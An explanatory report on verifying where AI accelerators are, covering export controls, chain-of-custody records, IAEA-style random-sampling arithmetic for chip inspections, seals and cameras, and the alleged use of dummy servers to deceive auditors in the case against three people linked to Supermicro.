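# Auditing data centres and detecting anomalies to verify where AI chips are

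## What does a chain-of-custody audit of AI chips have to establish?

AI accelerators, also called AI chips, are high-end processors, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, that companies use to train and run AI models. A chain of custody is the record of who has held such a chip, where and when, from manufacture to disposal. Auditors compare that record with what they find in warehouses and data centres to detect diversion, the movement of a chip to a place, owner or user other than the one its holder declared or a government licensed. They also use the record to determine who is responsible for a loss. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern AI, would make the last holder in the chain responsible for a diverted chip, which gives each company a reason to vet the next one before transferring chips to it.

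### Why anyone checks

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since August 2022. That October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued a general rule on advanced computing chips, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened it a year later. By 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for any company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS told its officers not to enforce a broader worldwide scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Policy on somewhat weaker chips has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the United States imposed a licence requirement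 on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it lifted the restrictions. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set new terms for some sales to China, including a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. US chipmakers have since won approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 chips of this class, as The Korea Times reported in *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. A rule of November 2026 extended the controls to chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese customers over a network.

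The other reason is to support agreements between states to limit AI development, which so far are only proposals. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of accelerators, which, unlike software, are physical objects that can be counted. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early design for verifying rules on AI training, therefore proposes a directory of who owns each chip that every participating state could trust. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar register to help expose hidden clusters during a global pause on frontier AI. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue that checks developed for US enforcement of export rules could later support such agreements.

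### The route of one accelerator

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no chip factory, so each chip starts on a silicon wafer at a foundry, a plant that manufactures to other companies' designs. Few plants can do this work; *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* put the number able to produce chips at 14 nanometres or finer at fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023. The foundry or a specialist packaging firm then mounts the silicon with its memory and tests it. The record can be wrong even at this stage if the foundry's customer is ordering for somebody else. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions an investigation of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC over its role in fabricating chips for Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing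 Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packaging firms extra procedures for vetting customers, and foundries now send BIS quarterly reports on some customers.

The finished accelerator then goes to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which installs it in a server, often with seven others. From then on, commercial documents mostly describe whole servers, whereas a chip register lists individual accelerators. Unless the builder records the serial numbers of the accelerators in each server, an inspector cannot identify them from the server's label.

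Some customers buy chips directly from Nvidia or the server builder, but others buy through distributors, which makes the chips harder to trace. Avellar and Grunewald name only a few large distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics), but these rarely sell to end customers. They sell through resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" of an intended diversion. Warning signs in a transaction do create a duty to inquire, and an exporter may not deliberately stay ignorant. A foreign reseller who breaks the rules is also liable, but proving it requires company records, and perhaps site visits, in a country whose government has to cooperate. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip's full trail is not feasible,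 and they see document checks mainly as a way to confirm that US companies and their subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers.

A freight forwarder arranges the server's transport across borders. The records from this leg include an electronic export filing with its own transaction number, an air waybill or bill of lading, the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's report. An auditor can check whether the parties, quantities and destination in these records match the licence, but the records all describe what somebody declared was in the crate. In a Texas case that federal investigators broke up in 2025, smugglers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and CNAS collected reports of shipments relabelled as tea or toys. Smuggling is possible even though the machines can weigh several thousand pounds. Taiwanese authorities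 charged several people in August 2026 with smuggling 74 servers into China, an operation that, according to GZERO Media, relied on forklifts and shipping containers.

At the data centre, custody may involve three companies: one that owns the building, one that owns the server, and one that rents its computing power. The server's owner is often a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out accelerators. Records for export enforcement are poor at this stage, even though the chips are bolted down and drawing power. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, except from data centres with "validated end user" status, which report twice a year. For the rest, BIS has licence applications and export filings, which show the total shipped to a customer over time but not what is in the racks today.

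AI chips also leave data centres for legitimate reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite an operational study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of hardware and memory faults. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. The rate is low and comes from one well-run fleet, and it excludes older chips that owners retire or sell. An inventory entry reading "failed, replaced" could describe a chip that a technician shredded or one that somebody sold. For that reason, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes a registry that tracks chips past deployment until they are destroyed, modelled on nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping that tracks fissile material.

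### Four questions

An audit of this chain has to establish whether each chip is the one declared, whether it is at the declared place, whether the declared user is using it, and whether any undeclared chips exist. Avellar and Grunewald similarly divide the subject into location, user and use. They treat use separately, since a legitimate customer can still run a prohibited project.

Knowing where a chip is does not establish who is using it. Suppose a neocloud in Johor, the Malaysian data-centre hub, owns a server with eight H100s. In March it rents the server to a Malaysian bank. In June the bank's contract ends, and a company with a parent in Shanghai rents the same server through an intermediary. An inspector who visited in both months would find the same eight serial numbers in the same rack, so even a perfect location check would pass both times. The change of user would show up in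 the contract, the bills and the login records, though perhaps not clearly, because the intermediary's name may be the only one on them.

Such arrangements, known as remote access, are common. Chinese technology companies lease roughly 65 percent of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global figure quoted in The Korea Times. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, described a Shanghai start-up using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 32 racks that belonged to an Indonesian firm. No chips were smuggled, and the report presents the arrangement as legal. Who uses the chips has since come to matter legally. Under the November 2026 rule, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation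 when the use of their capacity changes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the bit length of each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a conversion of that figure to about 750 H100s. The start-up used about three times that many chips, from a newer and faster generation.

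An audit has to establish a chip's identity and location separately, because proof of one doesn't prove the other. Modern accelerators can produce an attestation, a statement about the chip's identity and firmware that the chip signs with a key held inside it. A valid signature establishes which chip replied, but not which country it replied from. Conversely, a machine found at its documented location may be a dummy server, a non-working replica with copied labels. US prosecutors allege that dummy servers were used this way in a case against people affiliated with Super Micro. Knowing who uses a chip doesn't establish its location either, since a company can ship its own servers to its own branch in another country and keep using them.

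Whether undeclared chips exist is the hardest of the four things to establish, because every check described so far starts from a record of which chips should be present. (Avellar and Grunewald note a crude exception: a building plainly too small for the shipment it supposedly received is enough evidence to start an investigation.) Everything on that record can pass inspection while a second, undeclared site runs at full power. Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq, where relying on visits to particular facilities contributed to their missing a clandestine weapons programme in the late 1980s.

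In principle a complete register could answer the question by subtraction:

undeclared chips = chips produced − (chips found at declared sites + chips in transit or storage + chips scrapped)

Because the totals are so large, a small percentage error in the count can hide many chips. Suppose factories have made 5 million accelerators and auditors can account for 4.95 million. The missing 50,000 could be in a hidden cluster, or they could be the result of late paperwork and mistyped serial numbers, and auditors can't tell which from the totals alone. Estimates of actual smuggling are close to the size of such errors. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 percent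 of the world's stock, so a global register with errors of 3 percent, all in one direction, could miss all of it.

Epoch AI's range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and its model allows anything from 10 to 80 percent. CNAS had earlier estimated a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The two estimates are compatible, but Epoch AI based part of its model on the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Neither estimate includes rented capacity, so neither would include the Johor server. Chinese records provide some evidence of where chips end up. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public and trade data, used them to trace restricted Nvidia chips to universities and research institutes.

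### The tools

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines most of the available checks into one system, with routine visits by certified third parties who neither run the site nor sold the chips. The closest existing practice in export enforcement is the end-use check, in which BIS, or someone acting for it, visits to check whether an exported item is where the exporter declared it would be and is being used as declared.

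- A count compares the serial numbers of machines and chips on the floor with those in the register.
- A log review sets utilisation logs (how heavily each accelerator ran, when and for whom) and access records (who entered or logged in, and what equipment went in or out) against the declared customers and projects.
- A tamper and firmware check looks for broken seals, opened enclosures and altered low-level software on the chips.
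- Automated monitoring runs between visits and raises an alarm when, for instance, a chip registered to one laboratory reports from another region, or a site draws more electricity than its declared chips should need.
- A surprise visit gives the operator too little time to borrow, hide or dress up equipment.

The usefulness of a check depends on its detection probability, which is the chance that it finds a violation of a given size if there is one, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags a site that has done nothing wrong. Few figures for either have been published. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of on-site inspection as high and of export-document checks as low, but they say these ratings are their own judgement and have not been tested empirically.

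## How many chips must an inspector examine, and how?

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that one inspector can examine about 1,000 chips a year. At that pace, an inspector would need about ten years to examine every accelerator at a site with 10,000. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample and calculate how large a loss they could have missed. The method comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting uranium and plutonium from peaceful uses. Like an inspector at a store of reactor fuel, a chip inspector would receive a list of numbered objects from the operator and have to check whether any were missing or had been replaced with look-alikes.

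### The inventory, step by step

Before the count, the operator prepares a list of every accelerator at the site, with its serial number, the server and rack that hold it, and its status (running, spare, under repair or in transit). The inspector compares the total with the book inventory, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the last physical count plus everything that has arrived since, minus everything that has left. If inspectors confirmed 9,800 accelerators last year, and the site has since received 260 and sent away 60, the operator should list 10,000. Accelerators can be counted exactly, so the gap should be zero, and even one missing accelerator needs an explanation. At a plant that processes uranium in bulk, a small gap is normal because every measurement has some error.

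Nothing should then move until the count ends, or staff could carry chips from a hall that inspectors have finished to one they have not reached. IAEA inspectors can seal material that they have not yet measured, which they call "freezing" it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests that inspectors watch the exits and examine whatever leaves a room they have not yet inspected. The servers can keep running, since only physical movement would affect the count.

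The inspector keeps a copy of the list that the operator can no longer change, draws serial numbers from it at random and asks to see those chips. Naming them a few at a time, while on the data-centre floor, leaves staff little time to prepare replacements.

At each selected server, a technician moves the customer's work to another machine, shuts the server down and opens the case. The inspector compares the serial number on the list with the one on the chip and the one read from it electronically. A match is evidence that the owner has not secretly resold the chip. An operator that does not want inspectors in its halls could instead remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes.

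A matching number does not prove that the chip works, so the inspector powers the server on, runs a calculation that the operator could not have prepared, and compares the speed and memory with the model's specification. An empty case fails at once, and a cheaper chip with an H100's label runs too slowly. The test has to cover every chip in the server, because a server listed with eight accelerators will still start if it contains only six. The IAEA calls this kind of shortfall a partial defect, as opposed to a gross defect, where all or most of the declared material is gone.

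Finally, the inspector accounts for repairs and spares. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, at which a site with 10,000 accelerators would replace about 45 annually. The inspector matches the serial number of each retired chip to a receipt from the manufacturer or the firm that shredded it, examines the spares on the shelf, and asks the repair depot to confirm which chips it has.

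Late paperwork causes false alarms. If the records are three months behind, about 11 entries on an honest operator's list will be wrong on any given day. A random sample of 59 chips would include at least one of them about 6 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 about 28 percent. A single mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions and draw another sample, as the IAEA does when it finds a defect.

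### The arithmetic of a random sample

Suppose that a share p of the listed chips is missing and that the inspector picks n chips at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a chip that is present. In a large stock one pick hardly changes the odds for the next, so the chance that all n picks miss the loss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The detection probability is what remains:

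detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 500 of 10,000 accelerators are missing, p is 0.05 and 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of detection. If 100 are missing, the inspector needs about 300 checks for the same chance. An inspector who checks 1,000 chips a year would take about three weeks to do 59 checks and nearly four months to do 300. The formula also implies that an inspector who finds nothing wrong in n checks can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a missing share larger than about 3/n. Several dozen chips could therefore still be missing after 300 clean checks.

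The exact version takes account of the fact that the inspector never picks the same chip twice. For N chips, of which k are missing:

detection probability = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects out of a. The correction is slight at 10,000 chips, where detecting the 5 percent loss still takes 59 checks and detecting the 1 percent loss takes 294, compared with 299 under the simpler formula. It matters more when there are fewer chips. If five out of 100 are missing, 45 checks are enough, compared with 59 under the simpler formula.

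Small losses take many checks to find. If ten of the 10,000 chips are missing, the inspector needs about 2,590 checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss, and if only one is missing, the inspector needs 9,500. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which applies the same formula to audits of data records, likewise finds that random audits are good at detecting widespread manipulation but poor at detecting a handful of bad items. Auditing a tenth of the records has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one bad record if there are fifty, but only a 10 percent chance if there is one.

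The IAEA uses an approximation that is easier to work out by hand:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

β is the chance of missing the loss that inspectors are willing to accept, and D is the smallest number of missing items that would matter. For the two losses above, it gives 60 and 296 checks. The IAEA's usual targets are lower than 95 percent. Its "high" verification level aims for 90 percent, "medium" for 50 and "low" for 20, which for a 5 percent loss would mean about 45, 14 and 5 checks.

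For nuclear material, D is based on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). Chip inspectors also need a fixed quantity, because the same percentage means more missing chips at a larger site. Five percent is 500 chips at a site with 10,000 accelerators and 5,000 at a site with 100,000, yet 59 checks give the same probability of detecting either loss. To detect a loss of 500 chips at the larger site with the same probability, an inspector needs about 600 checks.

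A cheat could also spread the loss over many sites. If each of 20 sites loses 25 of its 10,000 accelerators, 59 checks at one site detect the loss only 14 percent of the time. Doing 59 checks at every site raises that to about 95 percent, provided that someone combines the results.

Servers complicate the calculation because chips tend to disappear eight at a time. The 10,000 accelerators fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, so a 5 percent loss might consist of 63 whole servers. An inspector who opens only eight servers to save effort, and examines all 64 chips inside, has a 34 percent chance of detecting that loss, since each server's chips are either all present or all missing. If the thief had instead taken one chip from each of 500 servers, the same inspection would have a 98 percent chance of detecting the loss. The inspector can't know in advance which kind of loss to expect, so it is safer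 to open 59 different servers and, with the cases already open, examine every chip inside.

### When the inspector can be fooled

So far the formulas assume that an inspector who reaches a missing chip will notice. If the slot is empty, that is reasonable, and a walk along the racks may be enough to find the loss. If a replica is in the slot, the inspector has to recognise it. The IAEA therefore separates the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it as defective. Call the second probability q. A single check exposes the loss only if it lands on a fake and the inspector recognises it, which happens with probability q × p, so the formula becomes:

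detection probability = 1 − (1 − qp)^n

The table applies it to the site with 10,000 accelerators, 500 of which are fakes. The values of q are illustrative.

| Chance q of recognising a fake | Chance that 59 checks detect the loss | Checks needed for 95 percent detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.9 | 93% | 66 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 119 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 299 |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

The inspector needs about five times as many checks at q = 0.2 as at q = 1. At q = 0, the inspector could examine all 10,000 chips and still report a full inventory.

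Even this may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that each fake gives the inspector an independent chance of detecting it. Replicas from one workshop will probably all look alike. Suppose q is 0.2 because only one inspector in five knows the detail that gives them away. The other four will accept every replica they see, however large the sample, so only better tests can raise the detection probability above 20 percent.

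Scanning labels gives a q close to zero against a dummy server with copied labels. Opening the case exposes an empty shell, though a well-made fake board may still pass. A calculation run on the server is much harder to fake, provided that the inspector first disconnects the network; otherwise a working chip in another building could supply the answers. The strongest evidence of a chip's identity is a signed reply to a number that the inspector has just made up, because a replica cannot produce the signature.

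*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calls for physical inspection as well as signed replies, because an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. Most such attacks damage the chip, and an inspector who examines it has a good chance of seeing the damage, especially if the manufacturer has used packaging that shows tampering.

Since the better tests take longer, the IAEA divides its sample among several methods, from a quick one used on many items to the most precise one used on a few. A chip inspector could do the same by counting every server, powering on 300 of them and opening 59. For each test, the 95 percent figure would then apply only to deceptions that test can expose.

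### Why the inspector must choose the sample

If the operator picks the 59 chips, it will pick ones that are present, and the detection probability falls to zero. An operator who can predict the inspector's choice, or put some rooms off limits, has nearly the same advantage. Suppose a data centre refuses access to a customer's locked cage that supposedly holds 1,000 accelerators. If the operator assigns all 500 missing serial numbers to the cage, no sample from the other 9,000 chips will find them. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013), a study of security screening, gives the general rule that inspectors should not exclude any item that could be the one they are looking for. Inspectors might still check spares and recently moved servers more often, as long as every chip on the list could be selected.

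Fixing the number of checks in advance is also better than holding a separate lottery for each chip. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* compares the two methods for 100 items, half of them bad. Drawing exactly one item finds a bad one half the time, while giving each item a 1 percent chance of selection does so only 39.5 percent of the time, because that lottery often selects nothing.

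Inspectors also need a rule for handling excuses. If an inspector asks for a server and is told it left for repair that morning, the check has failed unless someone can show where the server is. Baker suggests requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that a conveniently timed departure would itself break the rules. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* treats an owner's refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit.

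### Seals, cameras and borrowed chips

An inspection shows only what was in the racks that day. To avoid starting again at every visit, IAEA inspectors use seals and cameras to preserve what they call continuity of knowledge. Some of their seals are simple wire loops with a number and unique markings. Others have a battery-powered circuit that monitors a fibre-optic loop and logs every opening. A chip inspector who has verified a rack could run such a loop through its door and, at the next visit, check the seal without opening the servers. The inspector would also have to examine the rack, because somebody might be able to unscrew the back and leave the seal on the front door intact.

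Seals are hard to keep intact in a data centre because technicians need to open the racks. With four servers to a rack, the example site has about 313 racks, and its 45 chip replacements a year could break the seals on up to 14 percent of them. Other repairs, such as changing a fan or a cable, could break more. A broken seal does not prove that anything is missing. When the IAEA finds one, it verifies the nuclear material again, and a chip inspector could similarly add every rack with a broken seal to the next sample.

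Cameras help explain what happened when a seal broke. Baker proposes them for data centres, warehouses and transport, and for rooms that supposedly contain no chips, where they would show anyone installing racks. The operator controls the building, so the cameras need protection against tampering and a way to prove the recordings are genuine.

A site that is short of chips may borrow some for the day of the count. The IAEA lists borrowing as a way to conceal the diversion of nuclear material. An operator replaces what it has diverted with material from another facility, and inspectors count the same material twice. To counter this, the IAEA inspects several facilities at once or makes random visits at short notice. At fuel fabrication plants, it combines such visits with "mailbox declarations", in which the operator files its operating data in near real time so that it cannot invent a suitable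 shipment once inspectors arrive.

Serial numbers make borrowing harder with chips than with uranium powder. If site A lacks 500 accelerators and borrows 500 from site B, the total at A will be right, but the borrowed chips will have serial numbers from B's list. To hide this, the operator would have to change both the labels and the numbers that the chips report electronically. An inspector who only counts servers, or accepts photographs of them, loses this protection.

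### From missing chips to forbidden training runs

In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, adapted sampling to AI chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. He wanted to detect training runs that broke agreed rules, so inspectors would have to check how chips had been used as well as where they were. In his design, the firmware on each chip saves a short fingerprint of the model held in the chip's memory at random moments. An inspector who visits a sampled chip checks its serial number, reads the fingerprints and looks for tampering. The owner must then produce a training record that accounts for each fingerprint, so sampling one chip from a forbidden run is enough to expose it.

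The number of chips s to examine in each monitoring period is:

s ≥ [log(1 − P) / log(1 − (H/aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

P is the detection probability the inspector wants. H is the number of calculations in the forbidden run, a is the number one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the owner's total stock of chips. H/aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days, and H/aTC is their share of the stock, which corresponds to p in the earlier formula. The term with e is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one fingerprint during the monitoring period of Tm days, and it corresponds to q. With one fingerprint every ten days on average (f = 0.1) and a 30-day monitoring period, this chance is 95 percent. The last factor, Tm/T, spreads the checks over the length of the run.

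Chip inspectors could use the number of chips needed to complete a forbidden run as a counterpart to the significant quantity, since that is the loss that matters. Shavit calculated that a run of about 10^25 calculations would take 314 H100s a year. To catch such a run with 90 percent probability, inspectors would need 7 checks a year for an owner with 1,000 chips, 771 for an owner with 100,000, and about 77,000 for a stock of 10 million. For a future world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated 232,000 checks a year and 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The staffing estimate relies on his untested assumption that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

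The fingerprints are the hardest part of Shavit's design to put in place. He acknowledged that owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features it needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a later catalogue of verification methods, warns that any approach requiring new chips will be slow, because new chips take years to make up a significant share of the world's computing power. Inspectors could start checking serial numbers much sooner, but they would not learn what the chips had computed.

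### Chips that are not on the list

An inspector who samples only from the operator's list cannot find undeclared chips. If an operator declares 10,000 chips and hides another 2,000 in a warehouse, a sixth of its stock has no chance of being selected. Shavit's scheme therefore also needs a trusted directory of chip owners.

Baker, writing a month after Shavit, added a separate inspection that works in the opposite direction. Inspectors count the chips in the server rooms, choose some of them and look for their serial numbers on the list. They also search areas that supposedly contain no chips and compare the building with its declared layout to find hidden rooms. This can uncover undeclared chips at a declared site, but not undeclared buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the search for such buildings as so difficult that it recommends tracking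 the chips themselves.

The nuclear record suggests that states that cheat know where inspectors are looking. In the cases Baker reviewed, the known diversions from declared facilities under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards involved only tiny amounts of nuclear material, reportedly in countries such as Yugoslavia and South Korea. Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria built undeclared facilities instead.

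## What happened when inspectors checked real sites?

Sampling calculations hold only if inspectors turn up, choose which chips to check and can recognise a fake. In one case, US prosecutors allege that people linked to the server builder Supermicro sent real servers to China, then filled warehouses with dummies before inspections. In another, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, says that checks by several bodies found nothing wrong, but governments are still investigating where its chips went.

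### The charges against three people linked to Supermicro

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed *United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun*, an indictment of three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, told stakeholders that the three had deceived the company too, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the court papers.

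The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers from Supermicro as though for the company's own use. According to prosecutors, Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan before they went to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they were sent to China. Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1", and press reports name it as OBON. Tom's Hardware, in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, describes the intermediary as a Thai corporation whose servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

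Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. They speak of diverting "billions", but the only shipments to China on which they put a figure are those between late April and mid-May 2025, worth at least $510 million. That is roughly $170 million a week, about seven times Company-1's average weekly purchases over the two years. Messages in the indictment suggest the rush was to beat new export restrictions due to start on May 13. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, quotes a text that Liaw allegedly sent to an executive at Company-1 early in 2025: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" An honest customer might have hurried to beat the same deadline, so the jump would have justified questions without proving diversion.

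An auditor can't determine from either sum how many accelerators to look for. If an eight-chip server cost between $300,000 and $500,000 (an assumption, since prices vary with the model and the date), $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 to 8,300 servers, holding 40,000 to 67,000 accelerators. The $510 million would buy about 1,000 to 1,700 servers. The public statements don't narrow these ranges. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers", while the New York prosecutors' version of the same quotation has "significant quantities".

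Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The terms of his agreement with prosecutors are not public, and the court is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond; the court set his trial for 2 November 2026. Chang is a fugitive. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court. Sun's plea establishes his own guilt on those four counts but not what Liaw knew, and the account of the inspections below remains the prosecutors' version.

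### What the auditors and the federal officer saw

Company-1 was already Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, when it spent $99.7 million. As its orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff held shipments and started audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The compliance staff could have tested the leases by contacting the landlords or asking whether the buildings had enough electricity.

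The first audit took place in late 2024. According to the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Supermicro employee, to carry it out. This is one of two allegations in the case that touch on an inspector's honesty. It concerns Chang's choice of auditor, and the indictment charges no auditor with a crime.

The compliance team planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Sun and Chang allegedly responded by setting up dummy servers, in Supermicro boxes, in Company-1's warehouses. Sun wrote that the job would take about 100 people, as well as forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Supermicro's compliance worker was not in the warehouse, and prosecutors allege that he or she was enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun told Liaw afterwards that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses.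 New orders followed within days. Gerut writes of hundreds of dummy servers, while the U.S. Attorney's Office refers to thousands over the whole scheme.

In December 2025 BIS sent one of its own officers to do a post-shipment verification, an end-use check done after goods leave the United States. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly brought out some of the August replicas again and changed their labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded these preparations. Sun then answered the officer's questions under a false name, posing as an employee of Company-1's law firm.

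The display may not have fooled the officer. Prosecutors describe it as an "attempt" to pass the inspection, and filed a sealed indictment about three months later. The Commerce Department also took part in the investigation. The August audit is better evidence of a failed check, because Supermicro apparently kept accepting orders after it.

A larger sample would not have helped in either case. An inspector who checks n servers has a probability of 1 − (1 − qp)^n of finding at least one fake, where p is the share of servers that are fake and q is the chance that the inspector recognises a fake when examining it. If every server in the warehouses was a replica, an inspector who always recognises fakes would need to examine only one. If half were real, five checks by that inspector would expose the fraud with a probability of 97 percent, and if nine in ten were real, about 29 checks would give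 95 percent. But an inspector who only reads labels, or looks at pictures of them, has a q close to zero and could check all 2,107 units without finding a problem.

The table sets each thing that Supermicro or BIS relied on beside a check that would probably have exposed the alleged deception.

| What the check relied on | What prosecutors allege | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents naming Company-1 as the end user | The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records | Confirmation straight from the data centre and from the people supposedly using the servers |
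| Leases for data-centre space | Chang helped to produce false ones | A call to the landlord and a visit to the space |
| The audit of late 2024 | Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor | An auditor whom someone outside the sales side selects and supervises |
| The audit of August 2025 | Replicas stood in for servers while the auditor was elsewhere | An inspector on the spot who picks servers at random and has them opened and switched on |
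| The BIS check of December 2025 | Sun and a broker relabelled some of the same replicas | A signed reply from the chips in randomly chosen servers, matched to the factory's list |

The last two checks are harder to carry out in a warehouse than in a data centre. An eight-chip server can draw around 10 kilowatts, and a storage building may lack the power and cooling to run one. An inspector could still open a few cases there and send a few servers to a site with enough power. The inspector could also ask why the company would leave more than two thousand expensive machines in boxes to lose value as newer models come out. The company might truthfully answer that its data centres are behind schedule, which the inspector could check by visiting the building site.

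### The reviews by Supermicro's board

Supermicro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. By the time of its plea, it had set up an in-house export control programme.

The board also reviewed the company's exports in 2024, after its accounting firm, EY, resigned. A new director, Susie Giordano, worked with the law firm Cooley and a forensic consultancy on 11 export transactions that EY had noted. According to the company, she saw no evidence that anyone there had tried to evade the controls or knew that products might be diverted. Gerut (2026) points out in *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* that the alleged scheme was partly under way that year. The review may still have been right about the 11 transactions, since it is not public whether any of them involved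 Company-1. A check of transactions picked because they looked odd, rather than at random, also supports no conclusion about the rest of the company's sales.

After Liaw's arrest, two independent directors began another investigation with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. The investigation found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme, according to the company's account in UA.News' *Supermicro appoints Mark Long as CFO*. Prosecutors have served Supermicro with a grand jury subpoena covering the charges against Liaw and the company's compliance programme and internal controls.

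### Spot checks and smaller cases

The audit with the allegedly friendly auditor coincided with a wider round of checks. The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Some smugglers said they had passed these checks.

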